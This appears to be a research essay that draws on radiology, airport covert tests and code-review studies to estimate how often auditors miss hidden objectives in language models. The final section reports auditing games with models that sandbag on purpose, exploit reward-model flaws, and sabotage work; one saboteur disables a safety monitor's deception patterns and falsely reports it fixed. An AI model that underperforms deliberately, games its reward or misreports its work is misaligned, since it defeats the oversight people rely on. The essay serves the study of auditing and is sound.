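Becker and colleagues compared scattering such test cases through the work with grouping them. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of displays. Both methods improved detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. People also spent longer on displays without a target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

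When students had to look for both a T and an O, the test cases helped them find each letter only in proportion to how often it appeared in those cases. Eye tracking showed that their attention had shifted towards shapes resembling the letter they saw most often, but that they did not inspect more items or relax their standards. From the last experiment, Becker and colleagues concluded that the cases worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

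### An auditor who does not know what to expect

An auditor looking for any unwanted goal differs from the radiologists who missed the gorilla, because noticing odd things is part of the auditor's job. The physicians in the study by Kates and colleagues are a closer match, since they were told to report abnormalities in general and still mostly overlooked the misplaced eye examination. The MRI study suggests how much a specific instruction can help. The miss rate was 35% on routine reading and 7.5% among radiologists who knew which lesion to look for. Programmers reviewing code have also found a flaw they would otherwise have missed, once someone warned them about it.

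This is a reason to give several auditors different, specific suspicions rather than the same broad instruction. One could look for loyalty to a company, another for signs of sabotage and a third for favouritism towards some users. The 2024 review similarly recommends further review in medicine by people with different expectations or goals. A general warning about inattentional blindness would probably help less. Kates and colleagues cite earlier research in which knowing about the phenomenon did not protect people from it. Specific suspicions help only if one of them is close to the model's real objective.

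Rarity may make real audits harder than auditing games. Participants in a game know that hidden behaviours are likely, just as the six radiologists knew that cancers were likely in their laboratory session. An auditor who has examined dozens of models without finding a hidden objective is more like the radiologists in the clinic, who missed two and a half times as many of the same cancers. The comparison is loose, because an auditor spends hours or days on one model, whereas a radiologist may pass a mammogram within a minute or two. Fixed hours also limit early stopping, although the auditor still decides when to abandon a line of inquiry. Stricter standards should also be less of a problem in audits, where false alarms do little harm.

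Companies could borrow the method of Evans and colleagues and secretly include models with planted objectives among those their auditors examine. This would show how many of the planted objectives auditors miss in ordinary work, and it might make hidden objectives seem common enough to take seriously. But if Becker's results carry over, auditors would mostly get better at finding objectives like the planted ones. Practice on models trained to flatter, for example, might not help them spot sabotage.

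## How often airport screeners miss items that testers hide

American officials have been hiding test items among real passengers and luggage since at least 1978. In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a gun, a simulated bomb or another prohibited item through an airport checkpoint. The government keeps most of the results secret, and the two best-known figures come from leaks.

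### Tests by the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required passenger screening since 1973, after a series of hijackings. Airlines were responsible for the screening and mostly hired security companies to do it. FAA agents tested the checkpoints with standard objects such as guns, and the agency could fine an airline when a screener missed one. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a miss rate of 13% for 1978. The FAA and the airlines considered that rate alarming at the time. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987) covers 2,419 tests at major airports, of which screeners failed 496, or about 20%.

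The FAA stopped releasing its results in 1997, although it admitted to GAO that they were unsatisfactory. The FAA and a foreign country later tested their screeners with the same objects and procedures, and the foreign screeners detected the objects at more than twice the American rate. Since the foreign rate could not exceed 100%, the American screeners must have missed more than half of the objects, although they may have been harder to detect than those in the 1987 tests.

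Evidence from outside the United States is otherwise scarce. GAO visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, one of which was the FAA's partner in the joint test, but could not get performance data from any of them. Screeners in most of these countries had more training, earned more and stayed in the job longer than American screeners. At 19 large American airports, screener turnover averaged 126% a year. Inexperience could explain the gap in the joint test, but GAO could not tell which of these differences mattered.

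The FAA also reported progress in detection in 1999 that had not happened. It combined the results for standard objects and simulated bombs, which are harder to detect, into one detection rate. In 1999 its agents used more standard objects and fewer simulated bombs, so the combined rate rose even though the rate for each kind fell. For example, if screeners find 80% of guns and 40% of simulated bombs, and agents try 50 of each, the screeners find 60 of the 100 items. If the next year they find only 78% of guns and 35% of simulated bombs, but agents try 80 guns and 20 bombs, they find about 69.

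### The leaked results of 2015 and 2017

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, is part of the Department of Homeland Security. In April and May 2015, staff of the department's inspector general, who investigates its agencies, tried to carry inoperable handguns and simulated explosives through a sample of checkpoints. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that TSA officers had failed 67 of 70 tests. Their sources were officials briefed on the inspector general's report, and TIME attributed the same count to agency officials.

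That is a miss rate of 96%. If the 70 tests were independent, sampling error alone would leave the true rate for such tests between about 88% and 99%. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that John Roth, the inspector general, told Congress that TSA's internal tests had produced similar results, so the failures surprised neither his office nor the agency. In response, TSA revised its procedures and put about 98% of its screening staff through an eight-hour course by the end of that September.

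The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite a source familiar with the classified report, who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source answered, "You are in the ballpark." Fortune (2017) also reported the 80% figure, but took it from the same ABC source, so it is not independent confirmation.

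Nobody has published how many tests there were in 2017, which airports they covered or which items testers hid. The source said TSA had improved since 2015. If there were again 70 tests, a fall in the miss rate from 96% to 80% would be larger than chance usually produces. But the tests may have become easier, as the FAA's did in 1999, and outsiders can't check.

Less is public about the most recent round of tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, from March 2026, describes a classified report that the inspector general issued on 1 November 2025 about covert checkpoint tests. The report raised serious concerns about the screening procedures, but CBS News gives no failure rate. The table shows what is public.

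| Results from | Who tested | Number of tests | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | FAA | Not given | 13% |
| 1987 | FAA | 2,419 | 20% |
| By 2000 | FAA and a foreign country | Not public | More than 50% for American screeners (calculated) |
| 2015 | Inspector general | 70 | 96% |
| 2017 | Inspector general | Not public | More than half, perhaps about 80% |
| 2025 | Inspector general | Not public | Not public |

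### What a failed test measures

The figures for 2015 and 2017 are miss rates for whole checkpoints, including scanners, software, written procedures and staff. A checkpoint usually catches a hidden item only if something raises suspicion and an officer then finds the item. If the first happens with probability *a*, and the second then happens with probability *b*, the miss rate is

1 − *ab*.

Suppose the equipment and the officers watching it flag 60% of hidden items, and the officers who search the flagged passengers and bags find half of those. The checkpoint then misses 70% of the items, more than either step misses on its own. In one of the 2015 tests, the metal detector sounded, but the officer who patted the tester down did not find the fake explosive. Roth told Congress that his office's audits repeatedly found human error, often a failure to follow the rules, but he did not say what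 share of the 67 failures it caused. An interpretability audit in which a tool flags a feature and a person follows it up also fails if either step fails.

Testers can also pick the route where they are most likely to succeed. If a checkpoint has three routes, with miss rates of 10%, 20% and 90%, smugglers who choose at random get through 40% of the time, but informed smugglers who choose the weakest route get through 90% of the time.

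Accounts differ on how much the testers knew. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of TSA, called the agency's own testers "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. This description fits the inspector general's tests less well. Roth said that the testers of 2015 had no specialised training, and Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests* cites a source who said that those of 2017 were secretaries and administrative workers. But the people who carried the items may not have planned the tests, and Roth's office knew TSA well, having completed 115 audits of it in eleven years. The tests were probably informed attacks carried out by ordinary people.

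These results give the adversary view some support, since people who set out to defeat a checkpoint usually succeeded. They do not show how much deliberate concealment adds to the miss rate, because the tests with miss rates of 13% and 20% took place in different decades from those with rates of 80% and 96%, and used different equipment, items and testers.

None of the public results includes a false alarm rate either, and the miss rate depends partly on how many passengers officers search. In TSA's data, officers find hidden items more often on passengers selected for enhanced screening, which includes a pat-down and a bag search, so TSA excludes tests on those passengers when it compares results.

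Real weapons are also extremely rare. In 1999, screeners found 1,570 firearms while checking more than 2 million people a day, or roughly two per million people. Even a rate of 1% would be thousands of times higher. The mammogram study suggests that rarity alone makes inspectors miss more. Covert tests cannot separate this effect from the effects of good concealment or poor equipment.

### Why the tester's independence matters

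TSA runs many more tests than the inspector general does. From 2007, staff at each airport recruited people to carry prohibited items through the local checkpoints, in roughly 6,500 tests a year. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to repeat the same kinds of tests at 40 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that results differed at most of those airports and that officers did worse when the contractor ran the tests. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably made officers look better than they were. The rates are classified, so the size of the gap is not public.

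The likely reason is that officers recognised the testers. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding people whom the officers would not know. One small airport used new employees, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. Micah Zenko, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that testers may want their colleagues to succeed and give themselves away without meaning to. If officers recognise a share *t* of the tests and always pass those, a true miss rate of *m* appears as

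(1 − *t*)*m*.

If officers recognised four tests in ten and caught all of those, a checkpoint that misses 70% of hidden items would appear to miss 42%. Training would seem to have worked even if it had changed nothing.

In 2016 TSA replaced the programme with two parallel sets of tests. Local teams tested their own airports, while headquarters teams ran some of the same tests around the country as a check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the two sets over three half-year periods. In all three, the headquarters teams measured lower detection rates at checkpoints than the local teams did, both for items in carry-on bags and for items on the tester's body, and the gaps exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data. For checked baggage, the gap was within that limit. GAO does not explain this exception, but officers who screen checked bags do not normally see the passenger, so they would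 not recognise a local tester.

GAO's staff also observed some of the tests. Officers passed every local test that GAO watched and failed many of the headquarters ones. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, an officer said that staff there often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams assembled their own test items from partly different materials, which made some items easier to detect than others. Even so, TSA gave the local rates to the White House budget office every quarter as its measure of how well officers performed.

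Sometimes the leak was more direct. Defense Daily describes a message on an internal TSA network that told staff about a covert test and described the testers. The inspector general investigated the message in a March 2009 report. A senior official had tried to recall it within 14 minutes, but never told the inspector general that someone had compromised the tests.

Outside testers do not always produce worse scores. TSA officers must also pass an annual certification test, which an outside contractor marked until 2010. First-time pass rates dropped when TSA's own staff took over, because the staff marked more strictly. The contractor had been more lenient even though it had no reason to protect the officers. The covert test results probably depended on the officers not knowing the testers and on the testers having nothing to lose from a bad result, and a tester can meet one of these conditions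 without the other.

TSA's Office of Inspection, which tests the whole screening system, redesigned its own tests in 2016. Its testers tell the airport's security director only just before they begin. They test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word of a test spreads, and they cannot return to the same airport for a set period. Statisticians help to choose airports at random, and before seeing any results, the team decides which ones to exclude. GAO judged that this process gave good information. For one scenario the office ran 280 tests, four times as many as in the tests whose results leaked in 2015, but the outcome is classified.

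A company that secretly tested its auditors with models that had planted objectives would face similar leaks. The auditors might notice an unusual model name or release date, or learn that a colleague on the training team had been preparing something. An outside group could build and insert the models, but would still need to make them look like the company's ordinary models.

### What TSA did with its failures

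Covert tests are supposed to show what to fix, which requires knowing why officers failed. After 2016, TSA's testers had to assign each failure one of three causes: the officer did not know the procedure, carried it out badly, or did not treat it as important. They chose one cause more often than the others, and several told GAO that they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. A separate review in 2017 found that testers were unsure what the categories meant. TSA began to write better guidance, but suspended the work in 2018 while it reorganised its testing. Its data on why officers failed are therefore much weaker than its counts of failures.

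TSA also did not always act on what the tests found. In 2016, GAO reported that headquarters sent recommendations to the airports after each six-month round of tests, but did not require local directors to follow them or record whether they did. By September 2018, the Office of Inspection had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing such problems, and TSA had formally resolved none of them. In some cases, TSA had taken up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. TSA may still have done some work on the nine vulnerabilities, so some may have become less serious.

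Secrecy can also make failures harder to fix. In September 2025, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding from the latest tests to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Because TSA's leaders were not allowed to read the finding, they could hardly fix the problem. CBS News reports that Kristi Noem, then the head of the department, told lawmakers that all of the inspector general's recommendations had been carried out. The inspector general wrote in March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this. TSA had not sent its required response either.

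### Threat image projection

Covert tests and real weapons are both too rare to show how well each officer is doing. At the 1999 rate of two firearms per million people, an officer who screened 1,000 people a day for 200 days a year would find one about every two and a half years. Threat image projection provides more tests by adding a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The officer is expected to identify it and call for a search, and the software records the response.

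The FAA developed the system in the 1990s to keep screeners alert, train them and measure their performance. The agency planned to start installing 284 units at 19 large airports in April 1998, but technical problems delayed the installation, and by March 2000 it had only 30 machines in place for testing. TSA later inherited the system. Security directors review each officer's score every month, and officers who score below a secret percentage must take extra training.

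The system tests officers during their ordinary work, needs no actor whom they might recognise, and can present each officer with many more test items than covert tests can. It also makes threats seem more common than they are, which ought to reduce the misses that occur because real threats are rare. But it tests only the person who reads the X-ray image. Projection scores don't measure the performance of metal detectors, body scanners or pat-downs, so an officer could score well at a checkpoint that misses most of what covert testers carry.

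The choice of images also affects the scores. TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone catches with a harder one, and it reviews an image that many officers miss in case it is unrealistically difficult. This keeps the exercise useful for training, but a rise or fall in the average score may come from the images rather than the officers. The collection also contains only threats that someone thought to include. As with Becker's students, practice on these images may give officers little skill at recognising a new kind of weapon.

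GAO examined the system's records for 2009 to 2014 and decided not to publish any scores because too many were missing. In 2013, the worst year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. Some had new X-ray machines on which the software did not work, so TSA had switched it off for long periods. At others, staff had to copy the results from older machines by hand and did not do so. TSA had no way of checking whether every airport had reported. It had also never used the scores to look for national trends, because it regarded the system mainly as a tool for local managers.

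## How often code reviewers miss defects and vulnerabilities

Code review is the closest of the three comparisons to an audit, partly because program code, like the inside of a language model, is long and abstract. Reviewers are programmers who read a colleague's proposed change to a program before it goes into the product. They look for defects, which make the program do the wrong thing, and sometimes for vulnerabilities, which are defects an attacker could exploit.

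In 1976 Michael Fagan described a highly structured form of code review in which programmers met to go through the code together. According to *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016), Fagan found that programmers discovered most defects during the meeting itself. In a 1987 experiment by Victor Basili and Richard Selby, professional programmers found more faults by reading code than by testing it. Most organisations have since moved to lighter reviews, in which each reviewer leaves comments in an online tool. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) warns that findings about formal inspections do not fully apply to these reviews, so the best evidence on current miss rates comes from newer experiments.

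### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most were working programmers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug and one of two vulnerabilities in the change, and they did not mention security.

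In the version that 80 people reviewed, the program copied user input straight into a database query. This allows SQL injection, in which a user enters text that changes the meaning of the query to get data they should not see. Textbooks have long used this attack as an example. The other 66 people reviewed a version that let employees buy extra days of holiday but did not check the number they entered. An employee who entered a negative number would receive money instead of paying.

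Both flaws come from trusting user input, and much the same fix would work for both. Of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection, 28 (35%) missed it, while 52 of 66 (79%) missed the negative number. Reviewers who found the SQL injection mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. They had not been shown a standard attack that involved buying a negative number of holiday days, so they would have had to think of it themselves. Of all 146 reviewers, 70 (48%) missed the ordinary bug, which was of a kind that reviewers should check for under Google's guidelines.

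The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. The miss rates fell to 19% and 68%. Many of those who found the flaw on the second look said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning seems to have helped people who already knew that kind of flaw more than people who would have had to work it out.

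This part of the experiment had no comparison group, so some reviewers might have found the vulnerability on a second look without any warning. But almost half had missed the ordinary bug the first time, and none of them found it the second time, which suggests that the warning directed their attention instead of merely giving them more time. The warning also misled eight reviewers, who never found the negative number and said they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, settling for the first problem that fitted. Across all the reviewers, however, Braz and colleagues found no significant link between finding the ordinary bug and finding the vulnerability.

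Participants in an auditing game also expect to find something, and the experiment suggests this expectation helps most when the hidden behaviour is a familiar kind.

### Instructions and checklists

The follow-up experiment in 2022 did have comparison groups. Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. This time every reviewer got the same two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's private details to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break.

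The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One received no special instructions. Another was asked to look for security flaws and given a definition of one. The last two groups received the same request and a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 items, which the researchers selected and adapted from 78 published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The shorter one had seven, all relevant to the change. Both included items that pointed to the two planted flaws.

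| Planted flaw | Asked only to review (33 people) | Asked to look for security flaws (41) | Also given 22-item checklist (35) | Also given 7-item checklist (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private details in a log file | 97% missed | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| MD5 for passwords | 79% missed | 39% | 43% | 32% |

(The paper prints a figure that implies 39% in the last cell, but its counts, 13 misses among 41 people, give 32%.)

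The paper's main claim is that reviewers who were asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. Eight is the ratio of the odds, and the probability was three times as high. Of the 117 reviewers who were asked, 84 (72%) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 (24%) who were not. The odds, finders divided by non-finders, were 84/33 and 8/25. Tripling the probability is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction and a definition.

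The experiment detected no benefit from the checklists, but with about 40 people in each group, it could easily have missed an improvement of 10 percentage points. Some developers said they had looked at the list only after finishing the review, or not at all. Others used it and still failed because they didn't know enough to answer its questions. One had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. A checklist can remind reviewers to consider whether a method is safe, but those who don't know which methods are unsafe need it to name them.

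Earlier results on checklists were mixed. In one study that Braz and colleagues cite, students who inspected code with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms as students without one. Other studies found no significant difference. A list of known kinds of hidden objective might likewise remind an auditor to look for each one, but the auditor would still have to know its signs in a model.

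Developers who spent longer on the review were significantly more likely to spot the private details in the log. The link between time and spotting MD5 was weaker and could have been chance. The reasons people gave for their misses fit this pattern. Among developers told to look for security flaws, those who missed the private details usually said they had overlooked them, while those who missed MD5 usually said they did not know enough, which rereading the code would not fix.

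Finding one flaw did not appear to stop people from finding the other. In the published counts, 43 of the 117 instructed reviewers found both. Of the 73 who found the MD5 flaw, 59% also found the log file flaw, compared with 25% of the 44 who missed MD5. But reviewers who found one flaw were probably more skilled or more careful than those who missed it. The experiment had no versions of the code with only one flaw, so it cannot rule out satisfaction of search.

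A simple request to look for vulnerabilities may make so much difference because many reviewers don't otherwise focus on security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 people who review code. When first asked which kinds of problem they focused on, only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it, though some of them were probably giving the answer they thought they should. Most respondents worked for organisations that expected them to ensure security, but about two thirds said their company provided no training in it. Some reviewers in the experiments likewise explained that they had concentrated on the structure and readability of the code, and a few thought security was someone else's job.

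Neither experiment reports how often reviewers flagged sound code as vulnerable, so the instruction may only have made them readier to report a suspicion.

The participants were also volunteers. Of 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 did not finish it, and the researchers excluded another 15. Those who finished were probably more motivated than average, so other developers might miss more. But nothing was at stake in the exercise, and people may take more care with code their own company will use.

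### How many reviewers it takes

In a 2013 experiment described by Di Biase and colleagues, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones, as we would expect if they differed partly in how much evidence they wanted before reporting something. Edmundson and colleagues concluded that a team would need several reviewers to find a vulnerability, which could make manual review too expensive to be practical.

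The 2022 experiment allows a rough calculation of how many. If one reviewer misses a flaw with probability *m*, then *n* reviewers who work separately all miss it with probability *mⁿ*. To have a 95% chance that at least one finds it, we need

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *m*.

For the private details in the log file, this gives 98 reviewers if nobody mentions security and 5 if someone asks them to look for security flaws. For MD5, it gives 13 and 4. The figure of 98 is very uncertain because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found the flaw, and the true number could be below 20. In either case, the instruction helps far more than any plausible number of extra reviewers would.

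The calculation assumes that the reviewers are a random sample of people like those in the experiment. As with double reading in radiology, colleagues in a real team would probably miss some of the same flaws, so the team would need more reviewers than calculated.

### Why the records of real projects yield no miss rate

Experiments with 150 lines of code leave out much of what makes real reviews hard. Large open-source projects keep public records of their reviews, and two studies have used the records of Google projects to compare vulnerabilities that reviewers caught with ones they missed. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) studied Chromium OS, an operating system, and di Biase and colleagues studied Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based.

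Paul and colleagues searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words. They read the 7,572 matching comments and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a vulnerability. They collected the misses separately, starting from 239 vulnerabilities that the project had later discovered and fixed, and tracing them to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty code.

We cannot calculate a miss rate from these counts, because the search left out catches that reviewers described in other words, and the list of misses leaves out every vulnerability that nobody has found yet. The result also depends on what we count, since one vulnerability can go back to several reviews. Dividing the 374 reviews by the total of 890 gives 42%, but counting the 239 vulnerabilities instead gives 32%. Medical researchers use the same design, called a case-control study, to compare patients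 who have a disease with people who do not. This design lets them learn what distinguishes the two groups, but not how common the disease is, because their method of collecting cases determines the size of each group.

In the browser study, the apparent miss rate depends heavily on how the catches are counted. Di Biase and colleagues found 71 vulnerabilities that reviewers had caught, again by keyword search, and 114 that reviewers had missed, an apparent miss rate of 62%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two numbers.) They also read a random sample of 1,155 comments that reviewers wrote in 2014, and 11 of these, about 1%, raised a security problem. At that rate, the 60,655 reviewers' comments they had collected for the year would include about 580 on security. If each of those were a separate catch, the apparent miss rate would be 16%. That is certainly too low, since one vulnerability may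 attract several comments. This one project's records are thus compatible with apparent miss rates from 16% to 62%, and neither rate counts the vulnerabilities that are still undiscovered.

### Which flaws get through

Field records are more informative about which kinds of flaw reviewers miss. The table lists the main kinds in the Chromium OS reviews that Paul and colleagues collected. The percentages are shares of their sample, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

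| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it | Share missed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at once | 109 | 13 | 11% |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Reading or writing outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 | 28% |
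| Poor control of who may do what | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the program or understanding a lot of code around the change. A reviewer can spot a function they know is dangerous by its name. But they have to follow two parts of a program and work out the order of events to notice that one uses memory the other has already released.

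The search method may explain some of the contrast. The keyword list includes the names of several dangerous functions, so the search would have picked up most catches of that kind. It had fewer words that would identify a comment about unchecked input. But unchecked input does seem hard to spot, since most reviewers in the 2021 experiment missed the negative number of holidays. Reviewers in the browser study also missed 33 flaws and caught 8 in a group that includes use of memory after its release.

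The two field studies had different results for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. In the browser sample, reviewers missed 18 and caught 6, whereas reviewers of the operating system caught most of the similar flaws. Di Biase and colleagues were surprised by their result because they thought a reviewer could check for such flaws by reading the changed lines and a little code nearby. The studies categorized and sampled flaws differently, so their results may not reflect a real difference between the two teams.

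This pattern fits the earlier suggestion that auditors would miss objectives spread over many steps more often than objectives with a simple internal counterpart.

### What goes with a miss

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict whether a review had caught or missed its vulnerability. The model separated the two groups well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, and nine factors were significant predictors.

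Reviewers were more likely to catch the flaw when the review took longer, when they had often reviewed the same file before, and when they and the author often reviewed each other's work. The odds that they caught it were about four and a half times as high when the change was meant to fix a bug. Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more cautious about such changes, which would fit the experiments on instructions. Reviewers did worse when a change touched many directories and when the file had a long history of changes.

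People who had done more reviews in the project were less likely to catch a vulnerability. They may have been tired of reviewing or short of time, or their experience may have been with other kinds of problem. Projects may also give their most active reviewers the hardest changes. Records alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. In the 2021 experiment, where everyone had the same amount of code to read, developers who had reviewed code more often in the past year were instead more likely to find the vulnerability. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. Frequent practice may therefore help, but a heavy workload may cancel the benefit.

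The evidence on extra reviewers is also mixed. More than two reviewers took part in 39 of the 71 catches in the browser project, and di Biase and colleagues tentatively recommend using more than two. But they did not compare this with the number of reviewers in the reviews that missed something. In a few cases, a reviewer brought in a security expert who then found the flaw, so a review can have more reviewers because someone already suspects a problem. Among the Chromium OS reviews, which included both catches and misses, the number of reviewers made no significant difference once the model accounted for the other factors.

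Di Biase and colleagues also noticed that some reviewers who missed a vulnerability had approved code without automated tests for the affected part. The developers added tests only after the flaw was found. Several people surveyed by Braz and Bacchelli doubted that review was the right stage to look for vulnerabilities, because some appear only when the program runs.

### A flaw that someone hid on purpose

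The flaws in all these studies were accidents, or researchers had planted them to look like accidents. But two releases of XZ Utils, in February and March 2024, contained a deliberately hidden backdoor that could have let its author into other people's computers. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression programs included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for about two years and had become one of its maintainers.

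Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor at the end of March, about five weeks after the first of those releases. He had noticed that logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual and used too much computing power, and he traced the delay to the library. He had not been reviewing XZ Utils. By then the backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux, but hardly any of the stable versions that most organisations run.

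One case cannot give a miss rate, and the public may never hear of attempts that reviewers stop early. This case does illustrate the adversary view, because the person hiding the flaw had also earned the trust of those who might have looked for it. Freund found the backdoor by investigating a delay that its author had failed to remove. A more efficient backdoor would not have caused that delay.

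## How often people have missed planted objectives in tests of audits

In three tests from 2025 and January 2026, people audited language models in which researchers had planted something to find. They missed it in one of four audits, one of two models, and none of three, respectively. Numbers this small are compatible with almost any miss rate. A later test collected 104 audits from 25 people, but they audited records of research rather than models. In a single study, software carried out more than 11,000 audits. That is enough to learn what makes an objective hard to find, but it doesn't measure how often people would miss one.

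### Four teams and one model

In Anthropic's 2025 game, Marks and his colleagues gave four teams the same model with the same planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model is a separate program that scores a language model's answers during training, and its flaws mean that some useless habits earn high scores. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the model, which gives an idea of what the teams faced. The copy recommends films, urges people to vote, writes numbers with needless decimal places and puts populations after the names of countries. Each habit looks like a harmless quirk unless someone guesses that they all earn high scores.

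Three of the four teams in the game found the planted objective, according to the AuditBench paper by Sheshadri and colleagues. A reader's notes on the game, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, report that the fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. It had no access to the model's training data or its weights (the numbers that make up the network). Two of the other teams could also use sparse autoencoders. The notes describe the teams' task as explaining a suspicious behaviour and predicting related ones. If that is right, the teams started with a lead that the auditor of a new model may not have.

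One miss in four is 25%, but the uncertainty is enormous. The usual "exact" 95% interval contains every true miss rate *p* that would not make the result too surprising. At the lower end, the chance of at least one miss in four audits is only 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.6%.

At the upper end, the chance of one miss or none is only 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴ + 4*p*(1 − *p*)³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 81%.

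Even this interval assumes that the four audits were alike, which they were not. The fourth team probably missed the objective more because of its access than its skill. Simple methods that use only inputs and outputs also failed on the copy of the model.

### One team and five models

The sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute began with a practice round, in which the red team made only a token effort to mislead the blue team. In 40 person-hours, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms about the three models that were not sandbagging.

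The blue team did much worse in the final game, in which the red team tried hard. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It caught a sandbagging model called Oak, missed another called Cedar, and put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three models that were not sandbagging. Guessing by coin toss would have got 2.5 models right on average. In its report, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required it to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90%.

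In the second phase, the team trained models on one correct solution to a task from a test, then checked whether their scores rose on the whole test, as a sandbagging model's should. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also cleared one of the sound models. But it lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, so it no longer identified the sandbagging model it had caught before. The team now had two of the five models right.

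The team therefore missed one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, but a different one each time. Combining the two lists of suspects would have caught both, but only by flagging all five models, including the three that were not sandbagging.

Oak held back only on computer-security puzzles that required software tools, and the team ran out of time to train it on one of these. The team did train Oak on other tasks, and was reassured when its score on the puzzles did not improve. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single puzzle would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points, which they think would have persuaded the team that Oak was holding back.

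These models underperformed because the red team had trained them to do so in certain situations, so their behavior was closer to a reflex than to a deliberate bluff. Taylor and colleagues say a model that reasons about when to underperform could be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal what it is doing, or harder to catch, if it adapts to the auditors' methods.

### One auditor with two hours

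In the January 2026 test at Anthropic, the auditor was Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real pre-release audits. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteur models and below 50% for each of the two sound models. Even so, one of the sound models had filed a false report while monitoring other software.

The saboteurs did little to hide what they were doing. In one conversation, an employee asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur deleted the patterns the monitor used to recognise deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. The saboteurs were supposed to harm only Anthropic's work, but they also did some damage in unrelated programming tasks, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that an audit of this kind would catch a model that sabotages openly.

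The auditing agent without a person did much worse. Its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

### What small counts can show

The table gives exact 95% intervals for all three tests.

| Test | Auditors | Models | Time | Tools | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks's 2025 game | Four teams | 1 with a hidden objective | – | Chat for all; weights and training data for three teams; autoencoders for two | 1 of 4 audits (1–81%) | Not measured |
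| Taylor and colleagues, practice game | One team | 2 sandbagging, 3 sound | 40 person-hours | Chat and test records | 1 of 2 (1–99%) | 0 of 3 (0–71%) |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | One team | 2 sandbagging, 3 sound | 160 person-hours | Chat, test records and probes for deception | 1 of 2 (1–99%) | 3 of 3 (29–100%) |
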